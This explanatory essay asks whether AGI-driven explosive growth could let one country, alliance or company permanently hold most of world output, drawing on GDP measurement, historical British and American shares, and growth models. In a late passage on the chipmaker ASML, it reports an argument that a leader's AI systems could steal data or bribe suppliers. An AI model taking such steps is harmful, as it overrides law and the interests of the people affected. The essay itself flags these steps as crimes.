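# Whether explosive AI-driven growth could give one country or company a permanent majority of world output

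## What would it mean for one actor to hold most of the world's output?

Economies today can build more machines but not more workers, which limits their growth. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do most of the work that people do, that limit would disappear. Robots could build factories that make more robots, and output might grow many times faster than in any economy so far. A small group of economists and AI researchers has asked what would happen if one country, alliance or company reached that stage well before everyone else. That actor might come to produce more than half of the world's output simply by growing, without conquering or threatening anyone.

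The technology in question is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a machine that could do any job at ten times a worker's wage would replace very few workers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, instead defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can. This definition leaves out cost and physical labour. Binder thinks such an AI could do physical labour anyway, because a system good enough to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

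### How to measure a share of world output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services produced within a country's borders in a year. "Final" excludes anything producers use up in making other products, so the flour a baker buys is not counted separately from the bread. Gross national income (GNI) is the income a country's residents receive from production anywhere in the world.

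Suppose an American company owns a robot factory in Bavaria. The value the factory adds counts toward German GDP, and the German government can tax it. The profit that goes to the American owners counts toward American GNI. GDP and GNI are close for most large economies today. Automation could widen the gap, because more of the value of production would go to profits and less to wages, and a machine's owners can live in another country.

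Comparing countries also requires a common unit, and the choice of unit changes the answer substantially. One option is to convert each country's GDP into dollars at market exchange rates. This measures what the output could buy on world markets, so it is the right measure for a country that wants to import chips or acquire foreign companies. But it understates production in poor countries, where a haircut or a bus ride costs a fraction of the American price. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by using conversion rates at which the same basket of goods costs the same everywhere.

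The correction is large. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a worldwide comparison of prices, high prices inflate North America's share of world GDP at market rates by nearly ten percentage points and the combined share of high-income economies by nearly sixteen. The correction also raises measured world output, which the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $126 trillion for 2026 at market rates and $223 trillion at PPP.

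A third option is to count physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours of electricity and numbers of robots. Adding these together requires weights, and the usual weights are prices, so there is no purely physical equivalent of world GDP. This matters less when all industries grow at the same rate, because total output then grows at that rate whatever the weights. Binder's estimates of automated growth are based on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. The tables are in dollars but are detailed enough to track the underlying physical quantities.

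### Shares in 2026

No country comes near half of world output, whether measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October forecasts, puts the United States at $32.64 trillion and China at $21.55 trillion, or about 25 and 17 percent of a world total a little above $128 trillion. At PPP, China is ahead. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6 percent of world GDP in 2025 and the United States 14.6 percent.

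The European Union produces about 18 percent of world output at market rates and 14 percent at PPP. The Council of Economic Advisers puts the EU's share at 14 percent in 2025, down from 27 percent in 1980. It doesn't name the measure, but its 2025 figure matches the PPP share.

The "multiple needed" in the table is a rough measure of how far each actor is from producing half of the world's output. It is the factor by which the actor's output would have to grow, relative to everyone else's, to reach that share.

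| | Share at market rates, 2026 | Multiple needed | Share at PPP, 2025 | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 3 | 15% | 6 |
| China | 17% | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| European Union | 18% | 5 | 14% | 6 |
| US, EU, Japan and UK | 50% | 1 | 34% | 2 |

The last row bears on a claim that much of the later argument depends on. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, says that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world GDP. At market exchange rates, this is true by a small margin. *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), reports IMF GDP forecasts of $4.34 trillion for Japan and $4.27 trillion for the United Kingdom. Adding those to the American and EU figures gives almost exactly half of world GDP, and including South Korea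 and Taiwan brings the total to about 52 percent.

Measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), a US-led group does not hold a majority of world output. The 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced together produce 39.4 percent, and adding all of emerging Europe except Russia raises that to about 44 percent. To pass half, the group would need a member the size of India, which produces 8.2 percent. Whether an allied majority exists today therefore depends on the measure, and it is not obvious which is the right one. Output at market exchange rates shows who can outbid whom for scarce imports. Output at PPP is closer to a measure of the labour, materials and plant that a bloc could put to work at home, which an industrial build-out would draw on.

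### Why automation pulls the measures apart

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He does not try to convert this into GDP because the conversion relies on prices, which would change drastically in an industrial boom of that size. Once machines make everything, including more machines, goods become "exponentially cheap".

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Country A makes 100 units of goods at $1 each, plus $100 of services that only people can provide, such as live music or babysitting. The rest of the world makes 100 units of goods and $300 of services. A therefore produces half of the world's goods and a third of its GDP. A then automates, and its output of goods doubles five times, to 3,200 units, while the rest of the world's output stays the same. A now makes 97 percent of all goods. If the price of goods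 falls to 2 cents, A's goods are worth $64 and its share of world GDP is 35 percent, barely more than at the start. If the price falls only to 20 cents, A's share is 70 percent.

So a country could make nearly everything and still hold a minority of world GDP, if the price of what it makes falls faster than the quantity rises. Who gains from the cheaper goods depends on trade. Switching to PPP would not help, because PPP corrects for price differences between countries, not for goods becoming cheap everywhere relative to services. Valuing everything at the old prices would put A's share at 89 percent, but that assumes buyers still value the 3,200th unit as much as they once valued the hundredth. Binder also expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods, which would lower A's share further if most of the people providing those services live elsewhere.

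GDP has a second problem, which the economist Anton Korinek raised in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft report on explosive growth. GDP counts only final goods, meaning what humans consume and the capital goods that serve human consumption later. Much of what an AI system absorbs, such as energy and server maintenance, is an intermediate good and isn't counted. Korinek imagines two trading islands, one of humans selling oil and one of AIs selling services. Technology on the AI island doubles every year, yet the humans measure only modest growth, because AI services are a small part of what they buy and their energy keeps getting more expensive. He says one of his central scenarios is an AI take-off while the measured economy stagnates. His point applies fully to whatever the machines use up in running, but less to robots that build factories, since new factories enter GDP as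 investment.

The better measure depends on what one fears or hopes a majority would bring. Binder argues that physical output is the better guide to military power, human employment and material abundance. This seems right for weapons, since a drone's low production cost doesn't make it less dangerous. Monetary measures are better for things a leader would have to buy from others, such as land, minerals or shares in foreign companies.

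### Who the leader could be

In most of the literature, the actor is a country, usually the United States or China. A country has a territory whose GDP can be measured and a government that can tax, control exports and stop a province from breaking away.

A bloc starts from a larger base, as the table shows, but its members have to stay united. They may worry that a majority of the bloc will later do to the minority what the bloc did to outsiders. Some of the groundwork for a US-led bloc exists. The Council of Economic Advisers describes "Pax Silica", an American partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres.

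A company is an odder candidate than a country because it has no GDP. Its contribution counts toward the GDP of every country where it operates, and its profits count toward the GNI of the countries where its shareholders live. A company with plants on four continents could in principle account for most of world production while no single country did. Forethought considers this less likely than a country outgrowing the world but "strikingly plausible". In its view, a company would be better coordinated than a country and so better able to refuse deals that help its rivals catch up. But a company would also be subject to a government, which would have strong national security reasons to step in before the company's industrial strength exceeded the government's own.

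### Majority, permanence and coercion

The phrase "a permanent majority, gained without coercion" contains three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One actor might never reach a majority, because followers could grow as fast as the leader or falling prices could cancel out the leader's gains. Even if it did, the majority may be temporary. Forethought describes a case in which the leader reaches 90 percent of world GDP, then stops growing because it has hit the ultimate limits of technology, and the others catch up. The leader would then need another advantage to keep its majority, such as having claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead.

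An actor could hold a real and lasting majority of world output but rely on coercion to get or keep it. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means producing four times as much as a rival, including weapons. A leader could use that advantage to hold down competitors, and its share of output would then be weak evidence of what growth alone can do.

The boundary between peaceful and forcible dominance is also less clear than it sounds. Davidson's essay describes a route to dominance that involves no aggression towards other countries and breaks no international norms, but that route depends on the leader trying hard to keep its technology from spreading, most plausibly through wider export controls. Refusing to sell is not force, but a country cut off from the most important technology of the age might see little difference, particularly if the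 leader also pressed third countries to join the ban.

### Where the question comes from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superhuman AI could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

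In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a leader could still gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress were gradual. According to a comment in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a central reason to think a leader could is that leaks and spying spread ideas at a human pace, even when the leader is advancing a hundred times faster than normal.

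In an August 2025 essay, Davidson moved the question from military dominance to economics. He asked whether the country leading in AI could outgrow all the others combined, and what obstacles it would face.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026 by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI becomes durable dominance and when it brings only temporary gains. It models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. Dominance in this sense is narrower than holding a majority of world output, because a leader could leave one rival permanently behind and still produce well under half of the world's output.

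A month earlier, the Council of Economic Advisers had asked whether AI would bring a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Its evidence concerns who is ahead now. For instance, cumulative private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States, against roughly $50 billion in the whole EU. The paper is also a case for the administration's policies, which it reviews at the end. It leaves AGI mostly out of scope, on the grounds that machines able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth and a very different world.

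That exclusion affects how far one country's share could rise. The forecasts the Council collects for AI short of AGI range from a gain of about 1 percent in the level of GDP to one of 45 percent over ten years. If the United States received the full 45 percent and every other country received nothing, its share of world output at market rates would rise from about 25 percent to 33 percent. The Council also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines do all human work and output grows by 45 percent a year. If the United States grew at that rate while output in the rest of the world did not grow and prices stayed the same, it would produce more than half of world output in about three years.

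## Has any country held such a share before, and how did it lose it?

In the standard long-run estimates, no country has produced more than about a third of the world's GDP. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) gives that share to India in the year 1 and to China in 1820. Each also had about a third of the world's people. Output per person varied much less between countries then than it does now, so the most populous countries produced the most.

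Nineteenth-century Britain and the twentieth-century United States are closer examples of a country pulling ahead through new technology. The table shows their percentage shares of world GDP alongside those of some countries that they overtook or that later gained on them.

| | UK | US | Germany | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
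| 1600 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 29.0 | 22.4 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| 1870 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 1973 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 3.2 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 5.4 |

Maddison compares countries at purchasing power parity (PPP), using 1990 prices. The economic historian Jutta Bolt tested several alternatives and judged that price base "probably the best compromise" for historical work. The figures before 1870 are weaker, and Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that they contain a large amount of "guesstimation".

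### Britain and its empire

Britain's share of world GDP peaked at about 9 percent in 1870. Its share of world manufacturing was larger. That share rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 4.3 percent in 1800, 19.9 percent in 1860 and 22.9 percent in 1880, then fell to 18.5 percent in 1900, according to estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch reproduced in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

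Bairoch had few records of handicraft production. According to the blog post *De-industrialisation then and now* (2010), he guessed how many manufactured goods people in pre-industrial societies consumed, added factory output and subtracted the production that imports had displaced. The post argues that this method overstates Asian output in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. If so, Britain's share started higher and rose less steeply than Bairoch thought.

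Other estimates of the peak are higher. Rogers State University's *World Capitalism* gives Britain 32 percent of world industrial production in 1870 and 14 percent just before the First World War. Part of the difference between the estimates probably comes from handicrafts, which official returns of the time mostly missed. Even in modern industrial capacity alone, Britain had at most about 45 percent of the world total in 1860.

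All these figures leave out the colonies. Adding India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to the British share of world GDP gives 22 percent in 1870 and 18 percent in 1913. Adding all of Africa and the rest of Asia except China and Japan, much of which Britain never ruled, would bring the 1870 total to only 33 percent. More than half of the 22 percent came from India, which Britain had acquired by conquest.

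Military power also contributed to Britain's growth at home. In *Britain Was Too Small*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes an estimate that British incomes per person rose by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s, but would have risen by only 5 percent without the foreign markets that military power helped open.

### "Half of the world" in 1945

The common claim that the United States produced half of the world's output at the end of the Second World War refers to manufacturing. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a blog post by a sociology teacher, quotes a typical version from David McNally's book *Global Slump*: "American-based manufacturing accounted for fully half of world output". Taken literally, this can't be right, because manufacturing was at most 30 percent of America's own GDP, even at its wartime peak in 1943.

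It is very unlikely that the United States produced a majority of world GDP in 1945. Maddison has no figure for that year, but he estimates that in 1950 the rest of the world produced 2.7 times as much as the United States. American output was similar in 1945, so if it had been half of the world total then, the rest of the world's output would have had to more than double in five years.

The American share is larger when measured at market exchange rates. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018), which apparently uses that measure, puts it at 40 percent in 1960, 39 percent in 1970 and 26 percent in 1980. Today it is about 25 percent. The United States held a majority in at least one important industry, machinery, where it made about half of the world's output in 1913 and almost 58 percent in 1925.

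War accounts for much of the American peak. Between 1913 and 1950 the American economy grew by 2.8 percent a year, down from 3.9 percent over the previous four decades. Its share of world output still rose from 19 to 27 percent, because Western Europe grew by only 1.2 percent a year.

### How Britain's technology spread

Parliament tried to keep British technology in Britain. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (David Jeremy, 1973) lists ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799 to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice any British manufacturing worker to emigrate. Parliament repealed many of these provisions in 1824 and 1825, and the last controls on exporting machinery in 1843.

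People got around the laws. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant who built textile machines. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American visitor, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*.

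Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. In 1826, for example, a member of the House of Commons complained that manufacturers had to refuse foreign orders for machines while Britain's most skilful artisans emigrated to build the same machines abroad (Hansard, *Exportation of machinery*).

Having a machine was not enough to copy it. A mechanic in Philadelphia failed to assemble a spinning mule that had arrived from England in 1783, and Jeremy uses the episode to show that new machines needed someone who already understood them. In the 1820s, London engineers thought the French could copy textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, while manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought the French would need a full-size example.

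The bans do not seem to explain why Britain's lead lasted so long. Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising for almost forty years after the last of them ended. The United States had British spinning technology by about 1790, but it passed Britain in manufacturing output per person only between 1900 and 1913, according to Bairoch's figures, which Macmillan reproduces. It spent most of the time in between building factories, railways and a trained workforce, not obtaining designs.

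Britain lost its share mainly because other economies sped up. Its own growth slowed only slightly, from 2.05 percent a year between 1820 and 1870 to 1.90 percent between 1870 and 1913. Over the same periods, world growth rose from 0.93 to 2.11 percent a year. In the later period, Germany grew by 2.81 percent a year and the United States by 3.94 percent. German coal output rose from 7 percent of Britain's in the early 1820s to 68 percent in the early 1900s, according to Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*. By 1913 Germany had 17.7 percent of world industrial production and Britain had 14.0 percent.

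### How the American share fell

The American share of world GDP also fell, by 5.2 percentage points between 1950 and 1973, even though the US economy grew by 3.9 percent a year, as fast as in the late nineteenth century. West Germany and Japan grew faster, at 5.7 and 9.3 percent a year by Maddison's estimates. Japan's share rose by 4.8 points, but Western Europe's slipped a little because much of its rebuilding came before 1950.

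The United States helped to pay for this recovery. The Dupuy Institute describes the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, as an attempt to create stable and economically viable democracies. The United States was the leading economy and at the height of its political influence, but it chose to strengthen its competitors because it wanted allies more than a larger share of world output.

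Market exchange rates exaggerate how abruptly the American share of world output declined. At those rates, it fell from 39 to 26 percent in the 1970s, but at PPP it fell by less than one percentage point between 1973 and 2001. Much of the drop at market rates came from the dollar losing value against currencies such as the yen and the mark, which is a poor guide to how much each country was producing.

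According to Forethought, a country at the technological frontier can lose share because followers can grow faster by adopting existing methods, while the leader has to discover new ones. This catch-up growth was widespread in the twentieth century. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson found that manufacturing per person tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries between 1920 and 1990, most strongly from 1950 to 1973. Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes. Japan and Western Europe grew more slowly than the United States after 1973.

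China, which was much further behind, then became the main source of catch-up. Its economy grew by 6.7 percent a year from 1973 to 2001, and its share of world GDP rose from 4.6 to 12.3 percent. The IMF, which uses more recent prices than Maddison did, puts China's share at 19.6 percent in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that China's economy grew by 5.0 percent in 2025 and that its share is projected to reach 21.7 percent by 2030.

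### Would an eightfold rise give the United States a majority?

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson uses Britain's rise to suggest how large a share of world output an AI leader might gain. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution", he writes, and a similar increase would put the United States at about 70 percent.

Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying the 25 percent share itself would give an impossible 200 percent. The United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 produced elsewhere, so the new ratio is 8 to 3, which gives it 8 out of 11 units, or 73 percent.

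The eightfold rise is calculated correctly, but it runs from 1500 to 1900, and more than half of that period came before the industrial revolution. Britain's share had already grown from 1.1 to 2.9 percent by 1700. Measured from 1700, the rise is about threefold. The 1500 figure is also very uncertain. If the true share was 1.4 percent, the rise to 1913 was closer to sixfold.

The comparison also mixes two measures, because Maddison's shares are at PPP and the American 25 percent is at market exchange rates. At PPP, the American share is 14.6 percent. The table takes the rise in the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's over several periods, and applies it to both American shares and to China's PPP share of 19.6 percent.

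| Period of Britain's rise | Rise in ratio | US from 25% (market rates) | US from 14.6% (PPP) | China from 19.6% (PPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1913 | 7.8 times | 72% | 57% | 66% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3 times | 53% | 36% | 45% |
| 1700–1913 | 3.0 times | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 37% | 24% | 30% |

The United States would reach a clear majority only if the comparison starts in 1500. The industrial revolution began in the second half of the eighteenth century, for which Maddison has no figures, so the fairest multiple probably lies between 1.8 and 3.3. That range would give the United States between a quarter and just over half of world output, depending mostly on the measure used.

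A country's initial size may also matter. In 1700 the rest of the world's economy was more than thirty times as large as Britain's, so British exporters could multiply their sales many times before running out of customers. Today the rest of the world's economy is only three times as large as that of the United States at market exchange rates. A country that already produces a quarter of world output would have to rely much more on demand at home, including its own investment in new factories.

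### How automated labour differs

Neither country came near half of world GDP, largely because each had a small share of the world's people. In 1870 Britain had 2.5 percent of the world's population and produced about four times as much per person as everyone else. To reach half of world output, it would have needed to produce 39 times as much per person as everyone else. In 1950 the United States had 6 percent of the world's population and produced almost six times as much per person as everyone else, but it would have needed to produce nearly 16 times as much. New technology made workers in both countries more productive but did not greatly increase their number. As other countries adopted the same technology, the leaders' shares of world output moved back towards their shares of world population.

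Automated labour would remove this limit. The closest historical parallel may be the United States before 1913, rather than Britain. The American share of world GDP rose from 1.8 percent in 1820 to 18.9 percent in 1913, a larger proportional rise than Britain's and in a quarter of the time. Output per person roughly quadrupled, but population grew almost tenfold through births, immigration and settlement on land taken from Native Americans. A workforce of robots could grow much faster than that, without needing new land to settle.

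Countries behind the leader could build automated workers too, but shares of world output would tend less strongly towards shares of population than in the past. If two fully automated economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, however many people live in the smaller one.

A head start would also matter more. Between 1820 and 1870, Britain grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the world as a whole, enough to gain about 25 percent on it over twenty years. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's scenario, a two-year lead would make the leader's economy four times the size of a follower's on the same path. Followers would need to catch up in months, rather than the decades Germany and the United States took.

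Copying might also be faster. The spinning mule in Philadelphia was useless without a mechanic, but a copied AI model could itself supply much of the knowledge needed to use it. The hardware would be harder to copy. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that a spinning jenny was a fairly simple machine, while the equipment for making computer chips has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries.

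## How could a head start grow into a majority without coercion?

The first country to automate pulls ahead until the others automate too. Once every country has the same technology, its lead keeps growing only if large economies grow faster than small ones. Otherwise, it keeps the lead it has built up but gains nothing more.

### A head start under steady growth

Suppose the leader's output doubles every T years, and the followers start growing at the same rate L years after the leader does. During this head start, the leader's output doubles L/T times, which multiplies its output relative to the followers' by 2^(L/T). After that, the ratio stays fixed because everyone grows at the same rate.

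A leader with 25 percent of world output produces 1 unit for every 3 produced elsewhere. If its output doubles every year while output elsewhere stays constant, it produces 4 units for every 3 after two years, or 57 percent of the total, and 8 for every 3 after three years, or 73 percent. If its output doubles only every two years, a two-year head start brings it to 2 units for every 3, or 40 percent. The table gives the leader's final share for other doubling times and head starts, always starting from 25 percent.

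| Doubling time | 6-month head start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 40% | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 year | 32% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 2 years | 28% | 32% | 40% | 49% |

Only the number of times the leader's output doubles matters. A leader that starts with 25 percent of world output needs 1.6 doublings to reach half and 4.8 to reach 90 percent. Measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), China would need 2.0 doublings to reach half and the United States 2.5. Ordinary growth elsewhere makes little difference. If the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year, the leader's share in the example falls from 57 percent to 56 percent.

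The assumption that the leader's whole economy doubles from the first day matters much more. Automated factories would probably start as a small part of that economy. If they begin as a tenth of the leader's output and only they double each year, a three-year head start raises the leader's share from 25 percent to 36 percent, instead of 73. A head start therefore matters most if it comes late, when automated production is already large.

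In the online discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argues that even Israel might outgrow the world from a six-month lead in AI, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A country with 1 percent of world output would have to double its output 6.6 times to reach half, or about once every four weeks to get there in six months.

### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson's main argument in the Forethought essay is that growth after AGI would be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. The argument starts from a feedback loop in which output buys automated labour, which produces more output.

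This loop alone produces fast but steady growth, because each robot takes the same time to build the next one. For growth to speed up, technology must also improve, so that each generation of robots takes less time to build. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature on full automation, also separate these effects. They find that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise the growth rate, and that automating research would accelerate the change.

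Economists disagree about whether growth would keep speeding up. Discoveries tend to get harder to make, which works against this acceleration. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes superexponential if two kinds of feedback together outweigh these diminishing returns. The first is that progress in one field of research speeds up research in others, and the second is that higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors is enough to send growth to infinity within six years.

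Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the standard growth models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In reality, extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. The essay still predicts that automated research will cause a technological explosion, so its objection is more about timing. Davidson himself notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

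To show what superexponential growth would do to shares of world output, Davidson uses the formula

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. At any moment, the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(kY0), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output approaches infinity. This is the country's blow-up date, and a larger economy has an earlier one.

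The table shows two economies that start with 60 and 40 units of output and don't trade or share technology. In the last column, the larger economy is assumed to be growing by 3 percent a year at the start, which puts its blow-up date 33 years away.

| Share of the time to the larger economy's blow-up date | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Time until the larger economy next doubles |
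|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 17 years |
| Half | 120 | 60 | 67% | 8 years |
| Nine tenths | 600 | 100 | 86% | 20 months |
| 99 percent | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 2 months |

The larger economy gains only seven percentage points in the first 17 years. The rest of its gain comes later, once its output doubles every few years or faster. A country could therefore follow this path for a long time without seeming about to outgrow other countries.

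Davidson reaches a similar result by converting the difference in size into a lead in time. If two economies are on the same path, growing at 3 percent a year, and one is 50 percent larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as both speed up. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. This is the formula 2^(L/T) again, with the lead L fixed and the doubling time T shrinking. If the doubling time never fell below five years, the leader would end up about seven times as large, with 87 percent of the two economies' combined output.

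Being large can thus give a country the same advantage as being first, so the argument would hold even if every country got AGI on the same day. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year advantage in technology.

### Why no economy reaches its blow-up date

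Output can't be infinite, so no real economy can follow the curve to its blow-up date. Energy, land and materials are finite, and even a perfect factory needs time to build a copy of itself, so the formula can describe growth only until one of these limits starts to slow it.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite, according to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He thought that social, biological or ecological limits would hold it in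 check.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population nonetheless followed the curve from about 1700 to 2000, with a blow-up date (when the curve reaches infinity) of 2030. Growth then fell below the curve, and he expects the population to peak around 2030. By 2000, about nine tenths of the time from 1700 to the blow-up date had passed. If the larger economy in the table also left its curve nine tenths of the way to its blow-up date, it would hold 86 percent of output.

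One case can't show how far an automated economy would grow, and the cause of the slowdown might not apply to it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out in an essay on long-run growth that women in most of the world now have fewer children even as living standards rise, so more output no longer leads to more people. Factories that build robots would restore the link between output and the number of workers, because their owners could use extra output to make more workers for as long as that was profitable.

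Davidson's argument doesn't need infinite output. It needs growth to become very fast before it levels off.

### If the other countries trade as one bloc

The formula assumes that a country's growth depends only on its own output. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States has 25 percent of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another, their bloc is the larger economy. If everyone got AGI at once, then under the formula the American share would fall to 17 percent halfway to the date when the bloc's output becomes infinite, and below 5 percent nine tenths of the way there.

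The United States also couldn't easily bargain its way past half of world output, because without a deal it would stop trading and its share would shrink towards zero. Davidson thinks the natural bargain would leave every country's share unchanged. He adds that a century of trade hasn't given the United States a majority.

He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. Above that level, bargaining power shifts to the leader, because it could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. In the full argument, a head start, or growth on the scale of Britain's after 1500, first carries the leader past half, and the larger economy's faster growth then widens the gap.

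However, a narrow majority would give little advantage until close to the blow-up date. An economy that starts with a 51 percent share would have only 58 percent after 90 percent of the time to its blow-up date has passed, and 84 percent after 99 percent has passed. An early mistake or a few defections could easily cancel out such a small lead.

An alliance could skip the first stage if it already had more than half of world output. The United States and its allies have slightly more than half at market exchange rates, but well under half at purchasing power parity, which is probably the better measure here. If the excluded countries had the same technology and traded as one bloc, the allies would fall behind.

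That last condition may also fail, because the governments of China, India, Russia and Brazil might restrict trade with one another or accept separate deals with the leader. The leader could then do well with less than half of world output. Davidson's threshold is therefore the share a leader would need if everyone else cooperated fully.

### The cost of cutting off trade

Even a country with most of the world's output can't make everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips is the clearest case. Forethought points out that if the United States stopped trading, it couldn't produce more chips until it had rediscovered the know-how of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

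Davidson accepts that ending trade would be costly for the leader, but doubts that this would stop it from outgrowing the others. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might not have to cut off trade at all, since the threat would give the others reason to offer terms that preserved its advantage. He finds it especially plausible that the leader could instead reduce its dependence on trade gradually, so that its output kept growing, though more slowly for a while.

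His reply depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and falls to a third of its earlier level, while the rest of the world falls only to two thirds. The leader's share is then 43 percent, and it has lost its majority. Whether decoupling works would therefore depend on who controls the inputs that are hardest to replace, and today several of those are outside the United States.

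The loss would also last longer than he suggests unless the economy doubled in weeks. He says that a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for dominance, but an economy that doubles yearly would need about 19 months to recover from a fall to a third of its output.

In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much bargaining power a company like ASML would have. Davidson thinks it might demand a large share of the gains, because it could wait six months and work with the next AI developer instead. Kokotajlo replies that the leader's AI systems could buy the company, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and then build their own chipmaking machines in less than six months. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since such companies keep secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads, and he thinks that going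 through the suppliers would take many months. Several of Kokotajlo's workarounds would also be crimes, which makes them weaker evidence that a leader could become dominant peacefully.

The next objection, which Davidson finds the most convincing, is that followers would copy the leader's technology. The leader could slow the copying by refusing to sell to them, but it would be giving up trades that would make it richer in order to hold a larger share of a smaller world economy. He thinks an alliance set on outgrowing authoritarian countries might accept that tradeoff, and so might a small group that had seized power in a coup.

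### Splits within the winning bloc

Davidson's last objection is about precedent. If 100 people each controlled 1 percent of world output, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds, only two people would be left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a world in which no group ever outgrows the rest.

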